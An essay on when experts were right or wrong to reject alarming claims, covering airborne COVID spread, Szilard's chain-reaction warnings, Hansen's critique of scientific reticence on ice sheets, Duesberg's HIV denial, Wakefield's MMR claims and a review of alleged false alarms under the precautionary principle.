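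A committee's membership affects what it counts as proof. Hospital doctors learn, for good reasons, to trust randomised trials above other evidence, while engineers are used to using physics to work out where a particle will go. In a letter to its members, CATA (2025) summarises evidence that Cath Noakes gave to the Inquiry as an expert witness. In CATA's account, the IPC Cell looked for randomised trials of airborne spread but produced no evidence for its own view that the virus spread in droplets.

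A witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes a proposed trial that would have randomly assigned hospital sites to surgical masks or FFP3 respirators. Such a trial could usefully show whether respirators reduce infections among staff in practice, but it would be a poor test of how the virus spreads, because staff also share air at home and in canteens. Infections caught there would shrink any difference between the groups, as infections caught on school buses probably did in the trials of ultraviolet light.

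The wording of definitions also mattered. Until March 2022, British guidance required respirators for infections that spread "wholly" by the airborne route, which excluded a virus that people mostly inhaled but sometimes picked up by touch. *Letter RE airborne transmission inconsistencies and IPC guidance* (2022) records that officials replaced "wholly" with "predominately" on 15 March. But on 23 March, in the Technical Advisory Cell's *Effectiveness of PPE against SARS-Cov-2* (2022), an adviser to the Welsh government warned that England's next guidance would still treat COVID-19 as a droplet-borne disease, despite strong evidence for aerosol transmission.

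### What acceptance would have cost

The claim was unwelcome because accepting it meant that hospitals would need respirators for many more staff, people to check that the respirators fitted, and better ventilation. Governments would have had to improve the air in public buildings, whereas they could leave handwashing to individuals. Officials who had dismissed airborne spread as misinformation would also have had to admit a serious mistake. Jimenez and colleagues quote an unnamed adviser to a national government who privately wanted an approach that would "save face".

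There is less evidence that these costs caused the delay. Jimenez and colleagues think public health organisations were reluctant to call the virus airborne because they feared the budgetary, legal and labour consequences. That is plausible, but the claim comes from one side of the dispute, and a single anonymous remark is much weaker evidence than the contract that gave Ethyl a veto over research on lead. Jimenez and colleagues also cite writers who blame badly managed emergency stockpiles, which led to shortages early in the pandemic. A shortage is a good reason to ration respirators, but if officials let it influence what they told staff about the risk, they also denied staff the chance to protect themselves in other ways.

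In 2021, Greenhalgh and two colleagues offered an explanation that does not depend on money. They analysed public documents from the WHO, Britain, Canada and Japan using ideas from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. He compared science to a game in which the players compete for *scientific capital*, meaning prestige, positions and the power to decide what counts as good evidence. The players take the game so seriously that they seldom question its rules, a commitment Bourdieu called *illusio*. Greenhalgh and her colleagues argued that infection-control doctors held most of the capital, and so could dismiss the aerosol scientists' methods as weak and keep those scientists off important committees, while sincerely believing that they were upholding standards.

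This is a good account of how experts can exclude people who are right without acting in bad faith. But it would fit equally well if the aerosol scientists had been wrong, since established experts keep cranks off committees in the same way. Judging whether the exclusion was a mistake still requires examining the evidence about the virus.

### The findings of the UK inquiry

Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published her report on the health services on 19 March 2026. The *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* calls the initial guidance on infection "flawed" because those who wrote it assumed that the virus spread by contact and did not properly consider airborne transmission. In her statement introducing the full report, Hallett said that "fundamental flaws" in the approach had put patients and healthcare workers at risk.

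Hallett's (2026) first recommendation is that experts in how viruses spread should join clinicians on any future equivalent of the IPC Cell, and that its guidance should allow for every plausible route of infection until there is enough evidence to rule one out. Kehoe persuaded officials to wait for proof of harm before acting on leaded petrol, whereas Hallett would have hospitals take precautions first and relax them as the evidence comes in. Her rule could be expensive if a committee found every route plausible, and a committee of people with the same training might again dismiss one too soon, which is a reason to adopt both parts of the recommendation together.

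In its final letter to members, CATA (2026) said it had been vindicated but complained that part of the dispute was unresolved. Susan Hopkins, the chief executive of the UK Health Security Agency, had said that FFP3 respirators are no more effective than surgical masks, a claim CATA considers incorrect. The letter also said that, as of April 2026, the national infection-control manuals still followed the droplet model for routine care and reserved respirators for aerosol-generating procedures.

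## Warnings of future harm: the nuclear chain reaction and climate change

The claims about childbed fever, lead, ulcers and COVID-19 concerned harm that was already happening, so researchers could in principle count the victims. Physicists who feared atomic bombs in the 1930s and the first climate scientists to warn that ice sheets might collapse had no victims to count, because the harm had not yet happened. The physicists could settle much of their question in an afternoon with a neutron source, but climate scientists have had to wait decades to see whether their projections were right.

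### What Rutherford called moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that people who expected to get power from atoms were talking "moonshine". Twelve years later atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and writers have cited the remark ever since as a great scientist's blunder.

Rutherford's blunder looks worse in some reports of his words than in others. The historian Lawrence Badash (1986) quotes a version in which Rutherford ruled out atomic power "with the means at present at our disposal" and with present knowledge. The summary in *Nature* left out that qualification. A 1939 biography gives a third version, in which he doubted that anyone would ever control atomic energy well enough to make it commercially useful.

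The qualified version was correct. In 1933, physicists split nuclei by firing protons at them from an accelerator. Nuclei repel protons because both are positively charged, so the machine used far more energy than the few successful hits released. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) compares the idea to running an engine on antimatter made at the CERN laboratory. The version in the biography wrongly ruled out all future methods. Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein were among those who agreed with Rutherford, according to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*.

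Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* notes that he understood how much energy the nucleus held and feared it would be released before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. Badash thinks irritation at wild speculation probably provoked the remark.

### Szilard's missing element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), which draws on recollections he taped late in life, he described thinking it over as he waited to cross Southampton Row. A neutron has no charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could set off two more reactions, and a large enough lump of the element would sustain a chain reaction.

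The outcome depends on the average number of new reactions that each reaction causes, which physicists call *k*. After *n* generations, one reaction has become

*k*ⁿ.

If each reaction causes 0.9 more on average (*k* = 0.9), the average chain dies out after about ten reactions. If *k* is 2, the eightieth generation contains about 1.2 × 10²⁴ reactions, roughly half the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. Szilard thought of weapons at once because he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities.

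But Szilard did not know of any element that behaved this way. He first suspected beryllium, because its published mass suggested that it could break apart and release a neutron. This was a mistake caused by an error in the published mass of helium. He then wanted to test all 92 elements, and asked the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann for £2,000 to pay for it. Weizmann consulted Michael Polanyi, whose theory of adsorption was then out of favour. Polanyi thought someone should do the experiment, but Weizmann couldn't raise the money. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England.

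Szilard began applying for patents on the chain reaction in March 1934. He assigned the important one to the British Admiralty because that was the only way to keep it secret, and it remained secret until 1949. Szilard said he wanted to keep the idea from becoming public, but the historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard hoped to interest the military in paying for research. Grace was studying Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her main conclusions, with a warning that nobody had separately vetted them. She could not tell which purpose Szilard had in mind, but concluded that the patent achieved neither.

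### Whether physicists should have listened in 1934

Wellerstein read Szilard's patent closely for his blog, Restricted Data, and found it "a confused mess". In one of its examples, carbon absorbs a pair of bound neutrons and releases a single neutron. Beryllium then absorbs that neutron and releases another pair. This chain would never grow, and physicists had no evidence that such pairs existed. Wellerstein concludes that a reader in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed Szilard as something of a crank.

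A commenter on the blog who had studied the patent disagreed. Rutherford had proposed in 1920 that neutrons might be bound together, so the idea was respectable. Szilard's first application correctly named uranium, and a later one described an explosion above a critical thickness. The commenter pointed out that Szilard's colleagues had never read the applications, so they can't have rejected him because of the errors. He thought they did not believe atomic energy was possible.

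That last point is a good one about their motives, but it doesn't support the claim itself. Szilard reasoned soundly that a chain reaction is possible if such an element exists, but he could only guess that one did. He named uranium because it is radioactive, which does not show that neutrons can split it, so the physicists' doubt was not resistance. Their refusal to pay for a test is harder to defend, because £2,000 was little to spend on such an important question.

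The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, found that leading British physicists correctly thought Szilard's mechanism for a chain reaction was unworkable, and suspected that he wanted to profit from his patents. They also disliked his proposal that nuclear physicists should agree to keep dangerous results among themselves. Szilard predicted in the mid-1930s that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

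The money might not have helped Szilard. Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons in Rome in the mid-1930s and split it without realising, because he and nearly everyone else expected a nucleus to lose a particle or two at most. By the end of 1938 Szilard had given up too, and on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, just as chemists in Germany were discovering what he had been looking for.

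### Fermi's ten per cent

In January 1939 Szilard learned that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found that uranium breaks in two when it absorbs a neutron. He reasoned that the fragments would contain too many neutrons and should release some, and he cancelled his letter to the Admiralty. He wanted to keep the possibility of a bomb secret from the Germans, so he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University in New York, to speak to Fermi. Fermi had just arrived at Columbia from Italy.

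Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" The two men went to ask him why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and so could lead to a chain reaction, and when Rabi asked what he meant by remote, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". (People who warn about AI now retell the exchange, as in If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*.)

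The story comes from Szilard, who told it some twenty years later. Even if he remembered it perfectly, the story does not show that Fermi judged the physics badly. Something with a ten per cent chance can still happen, and nobody had yet detected neutrons from fission. Fermi also took the question seriously. By one account, he estimated the size of the hole that a kilogram of exploding uranium would make in Manhattan, and he soon began an experiment to look for the neutrons.

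Fermi and Szilard disagreed about how to act on a ten per cent chance. Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. This is a question of inductive risk, and Rabi's reply addresses only part of it. If secrecy were certain to prevent the harm, a ten per cent danger would justify it whenever the harm was more than ten times as bad as the damage done by secrecy. If secrecy had only a one-in-five chance of working, the harm would have to be more than fifty times as bad. Bohr doubted that physicists could keep important results from military experts. But with a war coming and Germany a leader in physics, the harm would easily have met even the higher threshold.

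### The experiments of 1939

Szilard's wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was before they would lend him money. A less wealthy friend, an inventor, wrote him a cheque for $2,000. Szilard used it to rent a gram of radium, which he placed in a block of beryllium. Radiation from the radium knocked slow neutrons out of the beryllium, and these split uranium. Neutrons from fission would be fast, so Szilard could use a detector to distinguish them from the slow neutrons that caused the fission. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn saw the fast neutrons in a single afternoon.

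Fermi's team at Columbia, using a neutron source borrowed from Szilard, also found that fission released neutrons, as did Frédéric Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski in Paris. The physicists then had to estimate how many neutrons each fission released. Fermi later said that a small difference in probability could have decided whether a chain reaction was possible. If each fission releases two neutrons, at least half of them must split another nucleus to keep the chain going, and many escape or are absorbed by other atoms. The Columbia team estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible, while the Paris team estimated between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5, so at least 40 per cent of the neutrons must split another nucleus.

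Weart's list of discoveries shows how much the physicists still had to learn:

| Date | What physicists had established | What they still needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Neutrons can split uranium | Whether fission releases neutrons |
| March–April 1939 | Each fission releases more than one neutron | Whether enough of them would cause further fissions |
| Spring 1940 | Carbon can slow neutrons without absorbing many, so a reactor could work | Whether anyone could build one in time for the war |
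| Spring 1940 | Enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 could be separated for a bomb | Whether any country could do so during the war |

The experiments of early 1939 therefore confirmed what Fermi had thought unlikely, about two months after he gave his estimate, but they did not show that a bomb was practical. Bohr and the French team thought bombs were many years away, if possible at all, and they were right about the kind they had in mind, which would have used tons of natural uranium. By about 1941 American officials had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort. According to Wellerstein, British scientists changed the officials' minds by showing that it might be much easier than they thought. Wellerstein and Grace both doubt that Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, which Szilard helped to arrange, did much to speed up the American programme.

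Senior physicists changed their minds quickly once they had evidence, contrary to Planck's principle. Blackett, who had called Szilard's ideas fantastic, supported his plan for secrecy in the spring of 1939. George Thomson, who had shown no enthusiasm for the ideas in 1933 or 1934, warned the British government about uranium after the French published their count of neutrons.

### The cost of keeping quiet

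Physicists found the science exciting, but secrecy was unwelcome because it broke the norm of sharing findings, which Merton called "communism", and could deprive them of credit for a discovery. Szilard tried to protect that credit by proposing that journals record when each paper arrived but delay printing it. Fermi disliked the plan but agreed to go along with the majority.

The French refused because Joliot believed in open science and his team feared losing both priority and funding for nuclear power research. They also doubted that every laboratory would honour an agreement that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. A press report had wrongly suggested that Americans had already published the same discovery. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published the French estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, and scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments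 about it.

A later attempt at secrecy was more successful. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, and Szilard asked them not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but the head of his department persuaded him to keep the result secret. German scientists then measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons.

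### Hansen and scientific reticence

Most climate scientists accepted that greenhouse gases were warming the planet, so they did not need persuading as the physicists had. Critics instead say they described the danger too mildly. James Hansen, then a climate scientist at NASA, made this argument about the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007). He used the term *scientific reticence* for excessive caution that stops scientists from telling the public about dangers they privately fear.

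He had physical reasons for worrying about the ice. When snow melts, the darker wet surface absorbs more sunlight and melts faster. Meltwater drains through the ice and lubricates its base. Warm seawater thins the floating ice shelves that hold glaciers back. Satellite measurements showed that Greenland and Antarctica were each losing about 150 cubic kilometres of ice a year. About three million years ago, when the world was only 2 or 3 °C warmer, sea level was about 25 metres higher, give or take 10. This evidence deserved to be taken seriously, although none of it showed how fast the ice would be lost.

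Hansen's evidence of reticence came mostly from his own experience. In the late 1980s, after he told Congress that human-made warming had begun, scientists at a conference told a journalist that most of them would probably agree in a secret ballot. They were bothered that he was telling Congress things "we are reluctant to say ourselves". Hansen also described a "John Mercer effect", named after the glaciologist who warned in 1978 that warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen noticed that scientists who called this warning alarmist seemed more authoritative to others, and he thought they did better at winning research money. After he published a paper on the likely effects of fossil fuels in 1981, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group.

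Hansen admitted that he could not prove that reticence existed, and that it had not been obvious whether Mercer or his critics were right. He cited Barber's article on resistance but thought other factors also mattered. The scientists Barber described rejected a discovery, whereas those Hansen described agreed with much of what he said but kept quiet. An outside observer cannot tell whether they were censoring themselves for fear of losing money or standing, or practising ordinary organised scepticism because they thought the evidence was too weak to justify a public statement.

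### The number that left out the ice

Hansen's main example was the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The panel projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres during the century. The range left out rapid changes in the flow of the ice sheets because the panel could not estimate them. The panel said so in the report, but many journalists treated the range as a forecast of the total rise and wrote that the danger had shrunk.

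Richard Alley, one of the report's lead authors, said that many people had wanted the panel to extrapolate, "but we dug our heels in", because they did not know enough to give an answer. Hansen offered a number. Suppose the ice sheets add 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and their contribution doubles every decade. The total after *n* decades is

2ⁿ − 1 centimetres,

which comes to 511 centimetres, or about 5 metres, by 2095. He conceded that he could not prove the doubling time, but was confident that his estimate was far better than a straight line.

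The first doubling did not happen on schedule. It would have meant that the ice sheets added about 2 millimetres a year to sea level between 2015 and 2025, but satellite measurements from the late 2010s put their contribution at roughly 1 millimetre a year. This doesn't rule out a rapid collapse later in the century, but it suggests that Alley and his colleagues were right not to adopt a figure like Hansen's. They could still have made it much clearer to readers that their projection covered only part of the rise.

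### Doubt from outside

Hansen first thought of the phrase "scientific reticence" while a lawyer for car manufacturers, who were suing California's air-quality regulator, was questioning him in court. Hansen had said the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The lawyer asked him to identify glaciologists who publicly agreed: "Name one!" He could not immediately think of any, although several had privately told him how worried they were.

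The scientists' silence and the lawyer's use of it had different causes. Glaciologists who said little were following their profession's habits or protecting their careers, and they did not deny that the ice was melting. The manufacturers had a financial reason to make the danger look doubtful. Fossil-fuel and car companies also paid for a public campaign, through groups such as the Global Climate Coalition, to persuade Americans that the science was too uncertain to act on. That campaign, which resembles Kehoe's defence of leaded petrol, can explain why the public and politicians doubted climate scientists, but it is poor evidence of resistance among the scientists themselves.

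Outside pressure may still have made scientists more careful, since an exaggeration would have given their opponents something to attack. This effect is hard to measure.

### Testing the "least drama" thesis

In 2013 the historian Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues, including Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer, generalized Hansen's complaint, arguing that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Hansen had stressed funding and professional pressure, but Brysse and her colleagues put more weight on scientists' own values, such as restraint and moderation, which lead them to distrust dramatic results and demand more evidence for them.

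If the thesis is right, projections should turn out too low more often than too high. Sea-level projections fit this pattern. In 2012, Stefan Rahmstorf, Grant Foster and Anny Cazenave reported that the sea had risen by about 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, compared with the IPCC's best estimate of 2. But they also found that surface temperature had followed the IPCC's projections closely, which does not fit the pattern. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007. After allowing for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences, 14 were consistent with the warming that followed.

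The same profession produced both sets of projections, so general restraint cannot easily explain why only one was too low. A simpler explanation is that models simulated air warming much better than ice movement. Hansen himself wrote that ice-sheet models generally lacked fast-flowing ice streams and realistic contact with the ocean. Leaving out a process that can only add to the total makes a projection too low, whatever the modeller's temperament. But restraint may have influenced the decision to publish a total that omitted such a process.

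Hindsight selection is also a problem for the thesis. A fair test would list projections before anyone knew how they would turn out, and count overestimates as well as underestimates.

### Whether warming has sped up

Record temperatures in 2023 and 2024 revived the argument. In 2025 Hansen and several colleagues claimed that global warming had accelerated, largely because new limits on sulphur in ships' fuel had cut pollution that reflects sunlight. They also argued that the climate is more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the IPCC's best estimate implies. Other climate scientists, including Michael Mann, replied that the warming was still within the range models had projected.

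Part of the disagreement is statistical. A few hot years can come from El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, without any change in the long-term trend. In 2024 Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues tested the temperature records and could not yet detect a recent surge beyond such fluctuations. In an analysis circulated in 2025, Foster and Rahmstorf subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun, and found a significant acceleration in warming. These results are compatible, because removing the fluctuations makes a smaller change easier to see.

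To be vindicated, Hansen would have to show that warming has accelerated more than models projected, and that his account of the ships' pollution explains the acceleration better than natural variation does. Acceleration alone would not be enough, because models also project faster warming when greenhouse gases keep rising and reflective pollution falls.

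## Alarming claims that experts were right to reject

People still tell the stories of the dissenters in the earlier cases because most of them turned out to be at least partly right. People tend to overlook the dissenters who were wrong. Peter Duesberg, a virologist at Berkeley, denied that HIV causes AIDS. Andrew Wakefield, a British medical researcher, suggested that the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) might cause autism. Both claims were unwelcome because doctors who accepted them would have had to admit that they were harming their patients. Both men presented themselves as victims of a medical establishment that punished dissent.

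### Duesberg's case against HIV

Duesberg had better credentials than most dissenters. In 1970 he and a colleague discovered the first viral gene known to cause cancer, and in 1986 the US National Academy of Sciences elected him a member. In March 1987 he argued in *Cancer Research* that HIV was not sufficient to cause AIDS and that nobody had good evidence that it was necessary. His friend Hehlmann (2026) acknowledges in the obituary *Prof. Peter Duesberg* that Duesberg never did experiments on AIDS.

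Duesberg thought an infectious disease should affect both sexes equally and appear within months. He also expected every patient to have plenty of the microbe, lose cells faster than the body could replace them, and have much the same symptoms as other patients. AIDS met none of these expectations. In America and Europe it mostly affected men, it took a median of ten years to appear, and the virus was hard to find in patients. Africans with AIDS tended to have different illnesses from Americans with AIDS. He concluded that HIV was a harmless passenger virus and blamed AIDS on recreational drugs, especially the nitrites that some gay men inhaled, and later also on AZT, the first drug for treating HIV.

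Some of this was fair criticism in 1987, when nobody knew how the virus damaged the immune system. Richard Horton, editor of *The Lancet*, reviewed Duesberg's books for The New York Review of Books in 1996. He noted that Duesberg had denied in 1987 that HIV kills immune cells directly, and that other scientists conceded the point in 1995. But Duesberg's list was a poor test of whether a virus causes a disease. It also led him to doubt that papilloma viruses cause cervical cancer, which vaccination against those viruses has since sharply reduced.

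People with haemophilia provided a better test. They needed injections of a clotting protein made from donated blood, some of which carried HIV. Darby, Ewart and colleagues (1995), in *Mortality before and after HIV infection in the complete UK population*, studied 6,278 males with haemophilia, of whom 1,227 had caught HIV from their treatment. Among those with severe haemophilia, about 8 in 1,000 died each year before 1985. The rate stayed at 8 among uninfected patients until 1992, but rose to 81 among infected patients by 1991–92.

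Recreational drugs can hardly explain a tenfold difference between patients with the same inherited disease. Doctors gave AZT only to infected people, so Duesberg could still blame that drug. But in one district of Uganda, where few people could have afforded AZT, adults with HIV were twenty times as likely to die as those without HIV. AIDS also largely disappeared among new recipients of blood transfusions after American blood banks began screening for HIV in 1985.

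### How researchers treated Duesberg

Smith (2024), in *HIV Denial in the COVID Era*, writes that most scientists ignored Duesberg's papers. He could still publish them: *Science* printed his arguments alongside a reply in 1988, and the National Academy's journal published ten pages by him in 1989. Publishing later became harder. In 1993 John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, refused to let him reply to a paper that disputed his theory about drugs. Maddox relented two years later, but offered him only 500 words.

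Duesberg also lost research money. He told Discover's *AIDS "Dissident" Seeks Redemption ... and a Cure for Cancer* that public funders had never turned him down in the 23 years before his 1987 paper. Afterwards the National Institutes of Health did not renew his main grant, and between 1993 and 1994 funders rejected six of his applications for cancer research. They also rejected three proposals to test nitrites, two of which the editor of *Science* supported.

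Horton thought Duesberg was wrong about HIV but called the way Duesberg was treated an "ideological assassination". Horton had a point about the nitrite experiments, which would have cost little compared with the AIDS budget. But evidence that nitrites damaged animals' immune systems would not have shown that HIV was harmless, so a reviewer could reasonably have preferred other projects.

Duesberg's supporters compared him to Galileo, according to Scientific American's *When Pariahs Have Good Ideas*, and Hehlmann's obituary compares him to Socrates. In 2009 the publisher Elsevier withdrew one of his papers from *Medical Hypotheses*, a journal without peer review, and he complained that he was being "censored". The journal's editor, Bruce Charlton, thought Duesberg's willingness to sacrifice his status was evidence that he was sincere. It probably was, but sincere people can be wrong. Clair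 Patterson lost funding after he warned about lead, and he was largely right, so losing funding doesn't show whether a dissenter is right.

The story of persecution also omits that Duesberg kept his post at Berkeley and his membership of the Academy, and that other scientists gave his later theory of cancer a respectful hearing, as Hook points out in *Scientific Dissent*. Hook adds that experts often test dissenting claims before dismissing them. The Mayo Clinic ran trials of the chemist Linus Pauling's claim that vitamin C could treat cancer, and many laboratories tried to reproduce cold fusion.

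### The cost of believing Duesberg

In 1997 a New York social worker with HIV wrote to Duesberg for advice. *Unconventional thinkers or recklessly dangerous minds?* (Cartwright, 2010) reports that one of Duesberg's collaborators replied on Berkeley notepaper that the virus was "extraordinarily harmless". The man went without treatment until 2004, when he was close to death.

The claim did far more damage in South Africa. President Thabo Mbeki read the writings of people who denied that HIV causes AIDS, and in 2000 he appointed an advisory panel and gave them nearly half the seats. More than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed a declaration that HIV was the cause. Mbeki's government still restricted antiretroviral drugs, which act against the virus, and turned down donated medicine.

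Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues compared the number of people who received antiretroviral drugs between 2000 and 2005 with the number the government could feasibly have treated, in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*. They estimated that the delay in providing the drugs led to more than 330,000 deaths and to 35,000 babies being born with HIV. According to AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths*, the economist Nicoli Nattrass estimated that 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007 could have been prevented if the whole country had matched the Western Cape, a province that defied national policy.

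Both figures depend on a judgment about how quickly a willing government could have acted. The drugs had serious side effects, and doctors knew less about managing them in 2000 than they do now. But a third model gives a toll of the same order of magnitude. According to *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, treatment prevented 1.72 million adult deaths from 2000 to 2014, and a prompt, well-used programme would have prevented 2.20 million, or 480,000 more. Those additional deaths cannot all be due to Mbeki's views on HIV, because the period includes several years after he left office.

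### Wakefield and the MMR vaccine

In February 1998, Wakefield and twelve colleagues published a study in *The Lancet* of 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism. For eight of them, parents or doctors recalled that the first signs had appeared within two weeks of the MMR vaccination. The researchers wrote that they had not proved a connection, but at a press conference Wakefield recommended giving children three separate vaccines instead.

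Children usually receive their first MMR dose early in their second year, when many parents also first notice signs of autism, so some parents will notice them just after the vaccination by coincidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600,000 children are vaccinated in a year, that 3,000 of them are autistic, and that their parents first notice the signs at random times over that year. About 115 families would notice the signs within two weeks of the injection even if the vaccine had no effect, and a hospital that attracted such families could easily find eight of them.

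To test the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, researchers had to compare vaccinated with unvaccinated children. In 2002 Kreesten Madsen and colleagues reported on 537,303 children born in Denmark, about 82 per cent of whom had received the vaccine. The vaccinated children were 0.92 times as likely to be autistic as the others, with a margin of error from 0.68 to 1.24. This ruled out a large effect but not a small one. A Danish study of 657,461 children in 2019 narrowed the range to 0.85 to 1.02, and found no added risk from vaccination among children with autistic siblings.

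Ten of Wakefield's twelve co-authors withdrew support for the paper's interpretation in 2004. That year the journalist Brian Deer revealed that lawyers hoping to sue the vaccine's manufacturers had been paying Wakefield. In 2010 the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found that he had acted dishonestly and struck him off the medical register. *The Lancet*, which Horton still edited, retracted the paper. By then the larger studies had answered the scientific question. The misconduct helps explain how the claim arose, but it does not show that the vaccine is safe.

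Wakefield denied wrongdoing and said that the authorities were trying to silence him. In 2016 he directed *Vaxxed*, a film that accused the CDC of hiding evidence of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. His supporters could correctly say that vaccine manufacturers had financial interests, but so did he. Anyone who considers experts' interests in such a dispute should also consider the dissenter's.

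The share of British two-year-olds who had received the MMR vaccine fell from about 92 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 80 per cent in 2003–04. In 2012–13 a measles outbreak around Swansea infected more than 1,000 people, many of them older children who had missed the vaccine during the scare, and killed one man.

### A review of 88 alleged false alarms

These two cases show that alarming claims can be wrong, but not how often. Critics of environmental and health regulation often make a related complaint, that governments act against dangers that turn out not to exist. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written by Steffen Foss Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, collects 88 alleged examples, mostly from a few books and articles by such critics.

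They counted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. Regulators had to have acted against the suspected danger, for instance with a ban or a warning label. Later evidence also had to show, with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more), that the danger did not exist. Only four cases qualified. Their list of the 88 cases breaks down as follows:

| Judgment | Cases | Example |
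|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Regulators took no action | 11 | MMR and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Acting against one danger created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

The other three false alarms were a feared swine flu epidemic in 1976, the supposed danger of eating irradiated food, and a maize disease that did not return as severely as officials expected.

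The review is good evidence that critics of regulation exaggerated their case, since 28 of the cases they called false alarms were real dangers. It is weaker evidence for Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between". A case remains undecided until someone shows with high confidence that there is no harm, which is often very difficult. If all 32 undecided cases proved harmless, and regulators had acted in each, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36.

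The choice of cases could also bias the result. Critics probably picked famous disputes, which tend to be ones with some evidence on both sides. Alarms that experts dismissed quickly seldom led to regulation, so the definition excludes most of the claims that experts were right to reject. Hansen and Tickner count MMR as an "unregulated alarm" because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. For their purpose that is reasonable, but it means that the review cannot tell us how often experts' rejections are correct. (They also write that people suspected thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, but the MMR vaccine never contained it.)

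### How much a rejection tells us

A better measure would follow every dissenting claim in a field until it was known to be true or false. Nobody has such a record, but invented numbers can show how the calculation works. Suppose that scientists make 200 dissenting claims, of which 10 are correct. Experts at first reject 8 of the 10 correct claims and about 186 (98 per cent) of the 190 false ones.

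| Experts' first response | Correct claims | False claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 8 | 186 | 4% |
| Accepted | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| All claims | 10 | 190 | 5% |

The experts rejected 80 per cent of the correct claims, yet 96 per cent of their rejections were right. The chance that a given claim was correct fell from 5 per cent before the experts responded to about 4 per cent after they rejected it. A rejection is therefore weak evidence against a claim. It would be evidence for the claim only if experts rejected a larger share of correct claims than of false ones.

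The result depends heavily on the share of claims that are correct to begin with. If 100 of the 200 were correct and the experts were just as likely to err, about 45 per cent of the rejected claims would be correct. The evidence for a particular claim therefore matters a great deal, because well-founded claims presumably prove correct more often than dissenting claims in general.

### Acting on a claim without believing it

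A 4 per cent chance is far too low to justify believing a claim, but it may be high enough to justify precautions. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, scientists must decide when it is strong enough, and that this decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. He thought we should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

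Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do. But scientists also make choices before they have a probability to report, as Heather Douglas showed in 2000 using studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists disagreed about which rats had liver tumours, and counting the doubtful slides as tumours made dioxin look more dangerous. Douglas argued that the consequences of error may properly influence such choices. In later work she insisted that they may affect only how much evidence we demand, and cannot themselves be evidence, since the prospect of harm does not make a claim more likely to be true.

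The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. This criticism conflates believing a claim with acting on it, since a scientist can reasonably withhold belief while supporting a cheap precaution.

In 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19, and President Ford's advisers unanimously recommended vaccinating the whole country. The epidemic never came, and after about 40 million Americans had received the vaccine, officials stopped the programme because the vaccine appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease.

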